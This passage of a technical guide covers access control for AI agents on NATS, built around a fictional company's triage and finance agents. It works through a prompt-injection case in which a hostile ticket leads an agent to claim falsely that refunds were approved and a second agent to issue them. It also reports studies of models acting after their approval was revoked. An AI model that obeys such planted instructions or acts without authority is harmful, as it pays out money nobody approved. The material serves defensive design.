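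An exported service may need a way to identify which account sent a request. If research could look up customers in the billing ledger, for example, the ledger service would need to identify those requests as coming from research. With signed accounts, an operator can export a wildcard subject and reserve one token for the importing account's key. NATS then lets each account import only the subject that contains its own key. This works like Cotal's sender token, but it identifies an account rather than an agent.

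### An agent in two workspaces

Acme might want an agent, match3, to compare research payments with the billing ledger. With prefixes, match3 needs one connection and two entries on its publish list, `ws.billing.ledger.lookup` and `ws.research.ledger.lookup`.

A NATS user belongs to only one account, so match3 needs two users and two connections if each workspace has its own account. Usernames must be unique across the server, so Acme might name them `match3-billing` and `match3-research`. With separate users, Acme could withdraw match3's access to research without interrupting its work in billing. One stolen credential would give access to only one workspace.

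Neither design keeps the data apart once match3 has read it. A hostile instruction in a participant's record could lead match3 to copy research data into a billing draft, and match3 would have valid permissions both to read the data and to write the draft. It is safer to run match3 only in billing and have research export a service that answers one narrow question, such as whether research approved a payment with a given number. match3 then never reads the participant's record.

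Dana has the same problem as match3 because she works in both workspaces. She would need a NATS user in each account, and her client would need two connections. But her editor permissions would exist only in the billing account, so no error in combining her roles and workspaces could make her an editor in research.

### What each design costs Acme

With prefixes, a new workspace is just a new name that Acme's issuer inserts into the usual patterns, and nobody has to change the server. An account takes more work because it needs its own users and an administrator has to enable JetStream for it. NATS gives each account separate storage, so if Acme moves billing into an account, it has to recreate the ticket stream there. A service that 20 workspaces share needs one export and 20 imports, or a connection to each account.

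Accounts also let an administrator set separate limits on connections and storage, so an agent that fills billing's storage does not stop research. But accounts can be misconfigured. Users left in the old `authorization` block after a move to accounts stay in the server's default account. The `no_auth_user` setting admits anonymous clients as a named user, so it can give them access to an account that Acme meant to close.

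Acme can keep its subject names in both designs, and triage7's permission list stays the same. The differences appear when somebody makes a mistake:

| What happens | Prefixes in one account | One account per workspace |
|---|---|---|
| triage7's subscribe list contains `ws.*.tickets.new` | It can read research tickets | It can read only billing tickets |
| triage7's publish list contains `ws.billing.ledger.*` | It can issue refunds | It can issue refunds |
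| scout's subscribe list contains `_INBOX.>` | It can read replies in default inboxes in both workspaces | It can read them only in research |
| scout's publish list contains `ws.*.ledger.lookup` | It can look up billing customers | It gets "no responders" |
| scout may publish on `$SRV.INFO.agents` | It can list the agents in both workspaces | It can list only research's agents |

The failure in the fourth row can mislead whoever investigates it. The request fails because no program in research answers it. The server does not report a permissions violation, because scout has permission to publish on that subject in its own account.

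Separate accounts would confine most of these mistakes to one workspace, and they would add little work for Acme, which has two workspaces and only one kind of message that has to pass between them. The choice would be harder for a company with 50 short-lived project workspaces and staff who belong to a dozen each, because with separate accounts every person would need a dozen NATS users. Such a company could use prefixes for most projects and keep separate accounts for workspaces where a leak would do serious harm, such as those with payroll or medical data.

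## Issuing, changing and withdrawing permissions

Acme can give the NATS server triage7's permission list in three ways. An administrator can write the list in the server's configuration file, but then only people with access to that file can add or change an agent. Acme can instead sign a credential for triage7 in advance, or run a service that works out the permissions each time triage7 connects.

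### Operators, accounts and users

With signed credentials, the server stores no list of users. It trusts one signing identity for the whole deployment, called the operator, which is not the person who runs the server. The operator signs each account, and each account signs its own users. Every identity has a public key, which others use to check its signatures, and a private key, which NATS calls a seed.

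When triage7 connects with a signed credential, the server makes three checks, according to NATS:

1. It sends triage7 a random value, which triage7 signs with its seed. The server checks the signature against the public key in triage7's user JWT.
2. It checks that the billing account signed the user JWT.
3. It fetches the billing account's own JWT and checks that the operator signed it.

Someone who copies the JWT without the seed fails the first check, someone who forges a user JWT fails the second, and someone who invents an account fails the third. Bearer users skip the first check, because they connect without signing anything. NATS offers bearer users for browsers, which have nowhere safe to keep a seed, and accounts disallow them by default.

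The billing team can now add triagers without touching the server. But anyone who holds the account's main key can issue a user with any permissions, including refunds. A scoped signing key is safer. It is an extra account key with a role name and a fixed set of permissions that applies to every user signed with it. In a NATS design record, mhanel and aricart (2021) strongly encourage these keys because someone who steals one can issue only users with that key's permissions.

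The user JWT then contains no permissions of its own. Whoever signs it chooses only a name, an expiry, an account and tags, which are labels such as `workspace:billing`. The server takes the permissions from the key's template and fills in any blanks from the name and tags. Acme's template for triagers might be:

```
publish:    ws.{{tag(workspace)}}.ledger.lookup
            ws.{{tag(workspace)}}.drafts.{{name()}}
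subscribe:  ws.{{tag(workspace)}}.tickets.new
            inbox.{{name()}}.>
```

In *Creating dynamic permissions within an account JWT in Go*, a discussion on the NATS project's site, a developer reports two problems. Tag values come out in lower case, and NATS subjects are case-sensitive, so a workspace identifier with capitals would not match. A blank inside a stream name also failed. The template therefore gives every blank a whole token and uses `inbox.{{name()}}` instead of `_INBOX_{{name()}}`. triage7's client has to use the same inbox prefix.

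The template fixes the role but not the workspace, so a thief with the triager key could sign a triager credential with the tag `workspace:research`. If each workspace has its own account, that credential gives no access to research, because the key is valid only in the billing account. If the workspaces share an account, Acme needs a separate key for each workspace, with the workspace's name written into the key's template.

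x1agent's *NATS mTLS* proposes another way to fill in blanks. It describes a planned setup in which the server and its clients identify themselves with certificates, whereas x1agent's current code connects without encryption by default. In the plan, each session's sidecar may publish on `x1.session.{{session_id}}.events`, and NATS supposedly takes the session ID from the sidecar's certificate. NATS describes these blanks as a feature of scoped signing keys, and its material does not support x1agent's claim about certificates. Nobody should copy this configuration without testing it, because the server may treat `{{session_id}}` as ordinary text. An auth callout can write the real session ID into the permission list instead.

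### An auth callout for triage7

A credential signed in advance cannot reflect whom triage7 is working for today. With auth callout, the server asks an external service to decide when the agent connects. Acme's configuration could look like this, with the keys shortened:

```
accounts {
  AUTH:     { users: [ { user: auth-svc, password: "..." } ] }
  BILLING:  { jetstream: enabled }
  RESEARCH: { jetstream: enabled }
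}
authorization {
  timeout: "2s"
  auth_callout {
    issuer: "ABJH..."          # the public key that must match the replies
    account: AUTH              # where the auth service runs
    auth_users: [ auth-svc ]   # connects without a callout
    xkey: "XAB3..."            # encrypts requests and replies
  }
}
```

NATS's *Auth callout* describes the exchange. For triage7, it runs as follows:

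1. triage7 connects and presents the ten-minute token from Acme's identity service, which names Dana as the user and triage7 as the agent.
2. The server generates a one-time public key for this connection. It puts the key, the token and some details of the connection in a signed request, and publishes the request on `$SYS.REQ.USER.AUTH`.
3. The auth service checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry. It also looks up whether Dana still belongs to billing.
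4. It computes the permissions that the user, role, workspace and task all allow, and adds triage7's inbox.
5. It replies with two JWTs, one inside the other. The outer one is addressed to the server that asked. The inner one is a NATS user credential with the account and permissions.
6. The server checks that both JWTs name the one-time key and carry the right signature. It then admits triage7 to the billing account and loads its permissions.

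The main contents of the inner JWT are:

```json
{
  "sub": "UA42...",
  "name": "triage7",
  "aud": "BILLING",
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "nats": {
    "pub": { "allow": ["ws.billing.ledger.lookup",
                       "ws.billing.drafts.triage7"] },
    "sub": { "allow": ["ws.billing.tickets.new",
                       "_INBOX_triage7.>"] }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` is the one-time key and `aud` is the account. Someone who captures this reply cannot use it for another connection, because the next connection has a different key.

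The request in step 2 also needs protection, because it contains triage7's token in readable form. The server stops every user in the auth service's account from publishing on the request subject, but not from subscribing to it, so any other program in that account could collect tokens. Acme prevents this by giving the auth service its own account and encrypting the exchange.

The auth service is one of the most powerful programs at Acme because it can place any client in any account that NATS lets it use. Callouts also work with signed accounts, where an administrator can list the accounts that the service may use. NATS by Example's *Auth Callout* sets this list to `*` (every account) and gives the service a signing key for each of its two application accounts. Acme could list only billing and research and give the service scoped keys, so that an attacker who took over the service could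 not create a user with wider permissions than the templates allow.

If an administrator adds triage7 to `auth_users` to make it connect faster, the server will skip the callout for triage7 and check only its entry in the configuration file.

### When the auth service cannot answer

If the auth service is down, the server waits two seconds by default and then rejects the client. Existing connections stay open. An outage therefore blocks new connections but doesn't let in unauthorised clients, which engineers call failing closed. Acme should run more than one copy of the service.

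The auth service depends on other systems that can also fail. hyperhive sends each client's token to an identity provider and admits the client only if the answer contains `"active": true`. Its change *feat(swarm): the auth-callout responder* lists a network error, a timeout, an HTTP error, an unparseable answer and a missing token as refusals. An attacker may be able to cause some of these failures, for example by overloading the identity provider, so none of them should let a client in.

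hyperhive also makes its service stop waiting for the identity provider before the server's two seconds are up. An answer that arrives after the server has given up has the same effect as no answer. The two time limits are in different files and different programming languages, so a test checks that the first stays shorter than the second.

Developers disagree about how to refuse a client. NATS reports that the callout libraries recommend not replying to bad credentials, because the delay slows down password guessing. hyperhive always sends a signed refusal, because the server cannot tell a silent refusal from a crashed service. hyperhive's method suits Acme better. triage7 presents a signed token, which an attacker cannot realistically guess, so the delay adds little protection, and with explicit refusals a timeout in the log points to a real fault. With either method, the reason for a refusal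 appears only in the server's log and is not sent to the client.

A service can also report success when the server has refused the client. In hyperhive, adding the `issuer_account` field to the inner JWT made the server reject every client while the service logged `granted=true`. That field is correct only with signed accounts. The developers found such problems by testing against a real NATS server, but they used a stand-in for the identity provider, so the connection to the real one still needs testing.

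### Dana leaves billing at noon

Suppose triage7 connects on Dana's behalf at 11:55, and Acme removes Dana from billing at 12:00. Synadia's *How Should NATS Auth Callout Permissions Change Dynamically?* confirms that the open connection keeps the permissions it got at 11:55.

| Remedy | When triage7 loses access to billing | Effect on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | When the connection closes, perhaps at 17:00 | None |
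| NATS credentials that last ten minutes | 12:05 | All of them reconnect every ten minutes |
| Closing triage7's connection | Just after 12:00 | None |
| Editing the template of its signing key | Just after 12:00 | The change applies to every agent under that key |

**Short expiry.** The auth service has to set the expiry in the NATS credential it signs, because a connection can outlast triage7's identity token. Credentials made with the ordinary `nats auth user add` command never expire. The server is designed to close a connection when its credential expires, but NATS's guide covers only clients that try to connect with an expired credential, so Acme should test whether its own server version closes connections that are already open.

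If the auth service accepts the identity token without checking current membership, the lifetimes of the token and the NATS credential add together, as in Dataverket's formula, so triage7 could keep its access for almost twenty minutes after Dana leaves. Acme can check membership at every callout, or make the NATS credential expire no later than the token.

A short expiry also makes agents more dependent on the auth service. If the service is down for fifteen minutes and credentials last ten, every agent loses its connection.

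**Closing the connection.** An administrator with access to the server's system account can close a connection with `nats server request kick`, followed by the client's ID and the server's ID. The auth service therefore needs a record of which connections belong to which person and agent. NATS clients normally reconnect at once, so Acme has to remove Dana from the membership list first. The auth service will then refuse triage7 when it tries to reconnect. A callout that began just before noon may finish just after Acme has closed the connections it knows about, so Acme should check for new ones a few seconds later.

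**Revoking a credential.** If Acme signed triage7's credential in advance, it can revoke the credential by adding triage7's public key and a time to the billing account's JWT. The server then rejects any credential issued for that key at or before that time. In NATS's demonstration, a revoked user could still publish until the administrator pushed the updated account JWT to the server. The push also disconnected the user. Removing a user without the `--revoke` option deletes only the administrator's local record, and the credential keeps working.

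Revocation is less useful with auth callout because each connection has a new key. If Acme revokes the key from 11:55, the server closes that connection, but triage7 gets another key when it reconnects. To keep it out, the auth service has to refuse the new connection. Revocations also accumulate in the account's JWT. Synadia's *nats excessive jwt size* recommends deleting expired entries, or replacing many of them with one entry that covers every user JWT issued before a given time.

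**Editing a template.** When the permissions on a scoped signing key change, NATS server 2.10.27 closes the connection of every user signed with that key (Debian's *accounts.go*). The clients get the new permissions when they reconnect. Synadia nevertheless recommends scoped signing keys where permissions change often and an operator wants to avoid deliberately disconnecting clients, and NATS's *Signing Keys* states that the server immediately updates the permissions of users signed with an edited key. Acme should test this on its own version before choosing templates to avoid interruptions.

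Version 0.4.0 of the `nats` command-line tool cannot edit a template, so an administrator has to delete the key and create another, which locks out every user signed with the old one. The older `nsc` tool can edit the permissions in place, as NATS's *nsc edit signing-key* documents.

Synadia recommends reconnecting for very large numbers of users and for infrequent changes to their rights, because this is simpler to run. For frequent changes, it recommends templates, provided that the number of templates stays manageable. Giving every user a separate key and template may work for hundreds or perhaps a few thousand users. Beyond that, the account's JWT becomes too big, because it holds all the keys and should not grow much beyond a few megabytes. These figures are a rule of thumb from the NATS community, not test results.

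A shared template avoids the size problem, but Acme can't use it to withdraw one person's access. If Acme edited the triager template because Dana had left, triagers working for Sam would lose access too. Acme has a few dozen agents and perhaps a few membership changes a week, so it should close the affected connections and use a short expiry in case it misses one. It can reserve templates for changes to a whole role, such as adding a new subject that every triager needs.

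### Grants for one action or one session

Some permissions should end after one action, long before a connection closes. x1agent, the agent platform whose sidecar holds users' tokens, stores such permissions as grants in a database. x1agent's *Permission grants* defines three kinds:

- A `once` grant covers one call, for example to delete a named folder.
- A `session` grant lasts until the agent's session ends, for example while the agent sorts an inbox.
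- A `persistent` grant lasts until somebody revokes it. An administrator might use one to let an agent start a particular helper agent.

Two calls can try to use the same `once` grant at the same moment. If the program first read the grant and then marked it as used in a separate step, both calls could find it unused. x1agent checks and marks the grant in one database statement, which in simplified form is:

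```sql
UPDATE grants
SET used_at = now()
WHERE id = 812 AND used_at IS NULL AND revoked_at IS NULL
RETURNING id;
```

The database lets only one call change the row. The other finds no unused grant, so x1agent tells the agent that it needs permission.

Only a logged-in person can create a grant, for example by approving an agent's request in the sidecar's consent dialogue. An agent cannot pass its grant to another agent. Revoking a grant leaves its row in the database, so an auditor can still see who approved it and when.

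The design has two weak points. First, the sidecar loads grants into memory when a session starts, and x1agent's description mentions no message that removes a revoked grant from this copy. An operator should test whether revocation takes effect before the session ends. Second, a tool grant records only a general permission, such as `gmail.read`. x1agent recommends `once` grants for actions such as emailing a specific person, but the record has no field for the recipient. Unless another check compares the approved recipient with the actual one, the agent could get approval to email one person and then email another.

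### Authority that lapses before the action

Closing a connection does not recall messages that the server has already accepted. Suppose Dana requests a refund at 11:59, JetStream stores the request, and the ledger service is busy until 12:03. By then Dana has left billing, but her request is still waiting, and NATS accepted it correctly because she had permission at the time. The ledger service will pay the refund unless it checks whether she still has permission.

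Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studied this gap between approval and action. His rule, commit-time authorisation, is that a service must find one complete and current justification for an action at the moment it makes the change permanent. The justification has five parts:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it have not changed, for example the version of the record that the approver saw.
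- Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
- The action matches the approved one exactly, including its target and contents.
- The task or branch of work that requested the action is still allowed to proceed.

All five parts must belong to the same approval. In the paper's example, somebody approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody approves a change to that version but later revokes the approval. The first approval is still in force but covers an old version, and the second covers the current version but has been revoked. A program that checked each condition separately could find one met by the first approval and the other met by the second, and so make a change that no valid approval covers.

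To find out whether such failures happen in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for three agent products, OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all 17. In 12 cases the product did something its approval did not cover, such as running an approved program with different arguments. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change, such as somebody rewriting a script that a user had approved running. Thirteen of the cases concern OpenClaw, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

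He also tested whether models notice a change for themselves. Five models carried out 18 tasks on test services, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions held. Partway through, he withdrew the approval or changed another condition. Each model faced 36 such runs with no signal, 36 with a notice of the change and 36 with a tool for checking the current status. The numbers below count the runs in which the model completed the task without authority. For Fable, they exclude runs that its provider refused.

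| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Even a notice can arrive too late, as it did in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, where the model had sent the change together with the preparatory step. Some changes without a signal were impossible to detect with the models' tools, so those runs show why the service has to make the check rather than that the models were careless.

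Ordinary tests of agents can miss actions taken after permission is revoked. On three retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the models changed customer records after the test had revoked their permission. The official scoring still gave them full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, collects signed evidence from the system responsible for each fact and looks for one complete justification for a change. The service that makes the change then checks again in the same database transaction as the write. In paired tests with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, 28 writes went through without CommitGate after their approvals had become invalid. The version with CommitGate refused all 28. In a separate coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published code to production in all 12 runs where the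 service did not check for revoked approval. When the service did check, they never published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs they followed their instructions to publish to a test site, for which they had separate approval.

The protected services' perfect record is limited evidence of the method's reliability, because the study scored them with the same rule they applied. The guarantee also fails if the rule leaves out a relevant fact or if a program can write to the database by another route. CommitGate was fast in the tests, adding less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

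If approvals and records are in separate databases, no single transaction can check both. In that case, CommitGate has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for one exact action. The ledger service uses up the reservation as it writes the record. Revoking an approval does not cancel a reservation already issued, so a ten-second reservation can leave the approval usable for about ten seconds after it is withdrawn. Shorter reservations expire before a busy service can use them. In one desktop test with 16 workers, almost none of the actions finished within a 100-millisecond limit.

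In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) assigns a version number, called an epoch, to an agent's authority. In his example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, the agent's trading limit shrinks and the epoch rises to 42, so the system rejects the order when it reaches the front. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

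Acme could keep such a number for Dana, raise it when she leaves billing, and have the auth service supply the current one for each refund request. The ledger service would then refuse her 11:59 request at 12:03 because the request carries the old number. This is simpler than CommitGate, but it would not detect changes made to the invoice after Dana approved the refund. To detect those, the ledger service also has to compare the invoice's version, the customer and the amount with what she approved, in the same transaction that pays the refund.

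## Delegated tasks and requests that NATS cannot judge

Acme adds a finance agent, pay5, to the billing workspace. Dana sends pay5 the refunds she has approved, and pay5 issues them by publishing on `ws.billing.ledger.refund`. triage7 still cannot publish on that subject. But customers often ask when their money will arrive, so Acme lets triage7 send questions to pay5 on `ws.billing.tasks.pay5.triage7`.

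A customer adds a line to her complaint telling any software that reads it to have the finance agent refund her last six invoices. triage7 follows the instruction and writes to pay5 that Dana has approved six refunds, and pay5 issues them.

| Message | Subject | Why the server allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The helpdesk publishes the ticket | `ws.billing.tickets.new` | The helpdesk may publish there, and triage7 may subscribe |
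| triage7 writes to pay5 | `ws.billing.tasks.pay5.triage7` | The subject is on triage7's publish list |
| pay5 asks the ledger for the refunds | `ws.billing.ledger.refund` | The subject is on pay5's publish list |

The server logs no violation, so the alert that Acme set for refund attempts by triage7 never goes off.

### Why every check passed

The server checks only the connection and the subject of each message. A question about a refund and an order to issue one can arrive on the same subject, and the server can't distinguish them because it doesn't read the body. When pay5 publishes its own request, the server treats it as a new message from pay5, with no record that triage7 prompted it or that a customer's ticket prompted triage7.

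pay5 is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this form of the problem: an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. Language models are prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace a similar path. A user asks an agent only to summarise invoices, but a message in the inbox leads it to request a payment from a finance agent. The read-only limit gets lost between the two agents, and the payment service sees a valid credential.

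*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines an agent as a confused deputy when (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R, where R is the set of permitted pairs of principal and resource. This covers an employee who uses an agent to read salaries that she may not see herself. It would miss Acme's case, because Dana, the user behind the task, and pay5 may both issue refunds. The principal without permission is triage7, in the middle of the chain.

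An agent with permission to message pay5 can therefore gain the use of pay5's own permissions, so Acme should consider those permissions before it lets triage7 write to pay5. Separate subjects for questions and orders would help only if pay5's ordinary code kept the refund tool from the model while it answered a question. That code could also refuse every refund request from triage7, since the server has checked the sender's name at the end of the subject. This would stop the attack, but it would also stop triage7 from passing on refunds that Dana had approved in reply to its drafts. To allow those, pay5 needs evidence that the approval came from Dana.

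### A signed record of the delegation

The `act` claim, which names the agent that uses a person's authority, can contain another `act` claim for the agent before it. A token that pay5 presents to the ledger service might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "pay5", "act": { "sub": "triage7" } },
  "aud": "acme-ledger",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "acme_ledger",
      "actions": ["lookup"],
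      "customer": "c-5512" }
  ]
}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, pay5, and the inner one names triage7, which gave pay5 the task. Acme's identity service signs the token, so neither agent can remove a name from the chain.

Checking the names alone would not stop the refund, because Jones and colleagues' rule excludes the earlier actor from the decision, and both Dana and pay5 may issue refunds. The limit has to be in `authorization_details`, which here allows only a lookup for one customer. When pay5 exchanges triage7's token for its own, the identity service must copy that limit or narrow it.

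The ledger service must also require such a token with every refund request. Otherwise pay5 could omit the token and rely on its NATS permission alone.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* shows a token of this kind that also names the task and is tied to a key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity and messaging software for agents, presents the token as an illustration and does not issue such tokens today.

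### Macaroons

Narrowing authority at each hop is called attenuation. With token exchange, an agent must ask the identity service for every narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. A macaroon is a list of conditions, called caveats, with an HMAC signature. HMAC is a function that takes a key and a text and returns a short code that nobody can compute without the key.

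Suppose the ledger service issues a macaroon to Dana, and triage7 wants a helper agent to check one customer's account:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "id-81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation = lookup")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "customer = c-5512")
```

1. The ledger service picks a secret key, K, and an identifier, `id-81`. It computes s0 and sends the identifier and s0 to Dana's client. This macaroon allows everything Dana may do in the ledger.
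2. Dana's client adds the caveat `operation = lookup` and computes s1, using s0 as the key. It gives triage7 the identifier, the caveat and s1, but not s0.
3. triage7 adds `customer = c-5512` and computes s2 in the same way. It gives the helper the identifier, both caveats and s2.
4. The helper sends all of this with its request. The ledger service looks up K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s2. It then checks that the request meets both caveats.

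The helper cannot remove the customer caveat, because that requires s1, which it cannot compute from s2. Adding `operation = refund` would not help either, since a request must meet every caveat, and no request is both a lookup and a refund.

If triage7 gives pay5 this kind of macaroon, pay5 cannot use it to get a refund. When Dana does approve a refund, her client can make a macaroon for that invoice and amount. triage7 can deliver it to pay5 but cannot change it to cover a different invoice. This protects Acme only if pay5 has no broad refund macaroon of its own. If it had one, it would again have two sources of authority and could use the wrong one.

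Only the ledger service can check its macaroons, because the check requires K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon without caveats. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, so anyone who steals one can use it within its limits. Birgisson and colleagues partly address this with third-party caveats, which require fresh proof from another service. Acme could add a caveat requiring that Dana still belong to billing, and have its identity service issue proofs that last a minute.

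Fresh proof also helps when somebody cancels a task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out that a helper may be waiting in a work queue and start after its parent task has ended. A one-hour expiry would let triage7's helper keep working until the hour was up, whereas a caveat requiring current proof of the task would stop its next request.

Macaroons take little time to compute. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and a conventional RSA signature took 458. Even so, macaroons remain uncommon. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an engineering post from the hosting company Fly.io, describes them as more talked about than implemented.

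Attenuation also cannot correct a first grant that was too broad. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that combine macaroons with a model that picks the scope for a task. The macaroons' signatures stop later agents from widening that scope, but the model may already have included permission for a refund that the task did not need.

### Why triage7 cannot narrow its NATS credential

An agent cannot narrow its own NATS credential as it could a macaroon, because a user JWT needs a signature from a NATS account key. If triage7 removed a subject from its JWT, that signature would no longer match, and the server would reject the edited JWT if triage7 signed it with its own seed.

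triage7 can of course use fewer permissions than it has, but it cannot give a helper a credential that enforces the difference. Giving triage7 a signing key would not solve this. With the triagers' scoped key, the helper would get the same list as triage7, and the account's main key has no limits at all.

The helper must therefore get its credential from Acme's auth service. triage7 names the subjects the helper needs, and the service intersects them with triage7's own list before signing the credential. IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), an individual draft, takes a similar approach. An authorisation server sets limits on what a group of agents may do for a task, and issues each member a token that stays within them. The limits can include a maximum number of requests, which a NATS permission list cannot express.

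### Checking the refund itself

An agent may be allowed to issue refunds and still request the wrong one. The recipient and amount are in the body of the request, so the ledger service or the refund tool has to check them.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes deciding which tools an agent can see from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. He read the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents work with a payment service. All of them let developers limit an agent's tools, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks calls that fail. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain checked only that a call was well formed before carrying it out, and the call redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account.

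His own program, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless all of these hold:

- An operator has listed the tool.
- Restricted values, such as the destination account, are on an approved list.
- The amount is a number within a set range.
- The call has an identifier that exposes repeats, if the tool requires one.

ScopeGate refused the redirected payout. It also blocked all 48 calls in a test set of attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reason for each refusal and try again. The test set had revealed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted NaN ("not a number") as an amount. The code checked only whether the amount was greater than the limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN.

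ScopeGate's list of approved accounts would not stop Acme's attacker, who is a real customer asking for money to her own card. A ceiling of $50 per refund would limit the damage but still allow six refunds of $50. Acme's ledger service could use a stricter check:

```python
def may_refund(amount, invoice, approval):
    return (
        type(amount) is int                      # whole cents, so never NaN
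        and 0 < amount <= 5000                   # at most $50 at a time
        and amount <= invoice.paid - invoice.refunded
        and approval.invoice == invoice.id
        and approval.amount == amount
    )
```

The third condition stops the total from exceeding what the customer paid. The last two tie the refund to Dana's approval. The ledger service must take that approval from a record Dana signed, not from triage7's message. Mellafe Zuvic states the general rule that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, the text that corrupts the request could also corrupt the check.

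A similar check can stop triage7 from looking up the wrong customer. If each lookup includes a ticket number, the ledger service can get the submitter's identity from the helpdesk and return only that customer's record. The ledger service could also limit the number of lookups per ticket. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent can combine individually harmless reads to learn something nobody authorised it to know, and they found no settled way to prevent this.

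### Stopping to ask Dana

pay5 should also be able to ask for an approval it lacks. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that give one another tasks, reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and has a standard way to do this. If Acme used it, a refund could run as follows:

1. Dana gives triage7 the task of resolving a ticket, and triage7 opens a task for pay5.
2. pay5 needs approval for the refund. It changes its task's status to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and names the action.
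3. triage7 cannot approve the refund, so it gives its own task the same status.
4. Dana sees the request and approves it.
5. An issuer gives pay5 authority for this refund, and pay5 completes the task.

A2A standardises the pause and its route back to Dana, but leaves most of step 5 to Acme. According to AGNTCY, the current draft of the specification does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Agents must not treat the pause as permission, or assume that a credential obtained during it covers later messages on the same task.

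An A2A request also has no field for the requested operation. The receiving agent infers the operation from free text, so a policy has no operation name to check. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation and the resource, and the receiver treats the declaration only as a further limit. Acme's ledger subjects already name the operation, but its messages from triage7 to pay5, like A2A requests, do not.

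AGNTCY's software can already require approval for a named tool and send a prompt to a person's device. The extension, the link between that approval and A2A's pause, and the format of the resulting credential do not exist yet.

pay5's model should not decide when to pause, because a hijacked model would simply carry on. MuleSoft documents a gateway policy that makes this decision in ordinary software: if a request lacks a required second token, the gateway itself returns the `auth-required` status. At Acme, the ledger service can refuse any refund without an approval, and pay5's ordinary code can turn the refusal into a pause.

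The prompt that Dana sees should take the customer, invoice and amount from the ledger, because the hostile ticket may have shaped any explanation that triage7 writes. The prompts also have to be rare enough for her to read. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many prompts lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals. They suggest narrow credentials and logging for low-risk reads, and a new approval for each payment or deletion.

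### *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, set out what these measures must achieve together. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output. A system passes if the agent still cannot exceed the authority it received, cannot use a stolen credential from another program, and leaves a record of what it did. From this they derive eight requirements.

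They compared these with the default behaviour of three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification.

| Requirement | The three frameworks | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| A signed chain links every hop to a person's grant | No | Partly |
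| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A credential works only for the program that received it | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation promptly reaches the services that enforce it | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log ties each action to its chain | No | No |
| Software outside the model makes access decisions | No | Partly |

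The frameworks don't claim to be authorisation systems, so their column shows what a developer has to add. Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit supports the result for LangGraph. The MCP column is less certain because a second table in the paper, which compares nine standards, rates MCP differently on key changes, revocation and logging. None of the nine meets all eight requirements, although macaroons meet those for signed chains, narrowing and decisions outside the model.

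Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a small program that issues a narrower token at each hop and checks every tool call. They compared it with a system in which all agents share one broad token and the model decides what to do. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked helper could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker and all 8,100 without it. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

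These figures show that the broker enforces its tokens, but they are little evidence of how hard the tokens are to get right. The helper could reach 1.5 actions because the simulation gave it tasks of that size. The tests did not use a live model, and the broker is not yet part of any of the frameworks. One test also confirmed that an attacker who can pass as the helper's program can use the helper's token. Both authors work at VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

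### Whether infrastructure should decide access

The paper's central argument is that anyone who hijacks a model that controls access gains that control, so infrastructure, meaning ordinary software outside the model, must decide what to allow. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) likewise proposes limits that do not depend on an agent's self-restraint.

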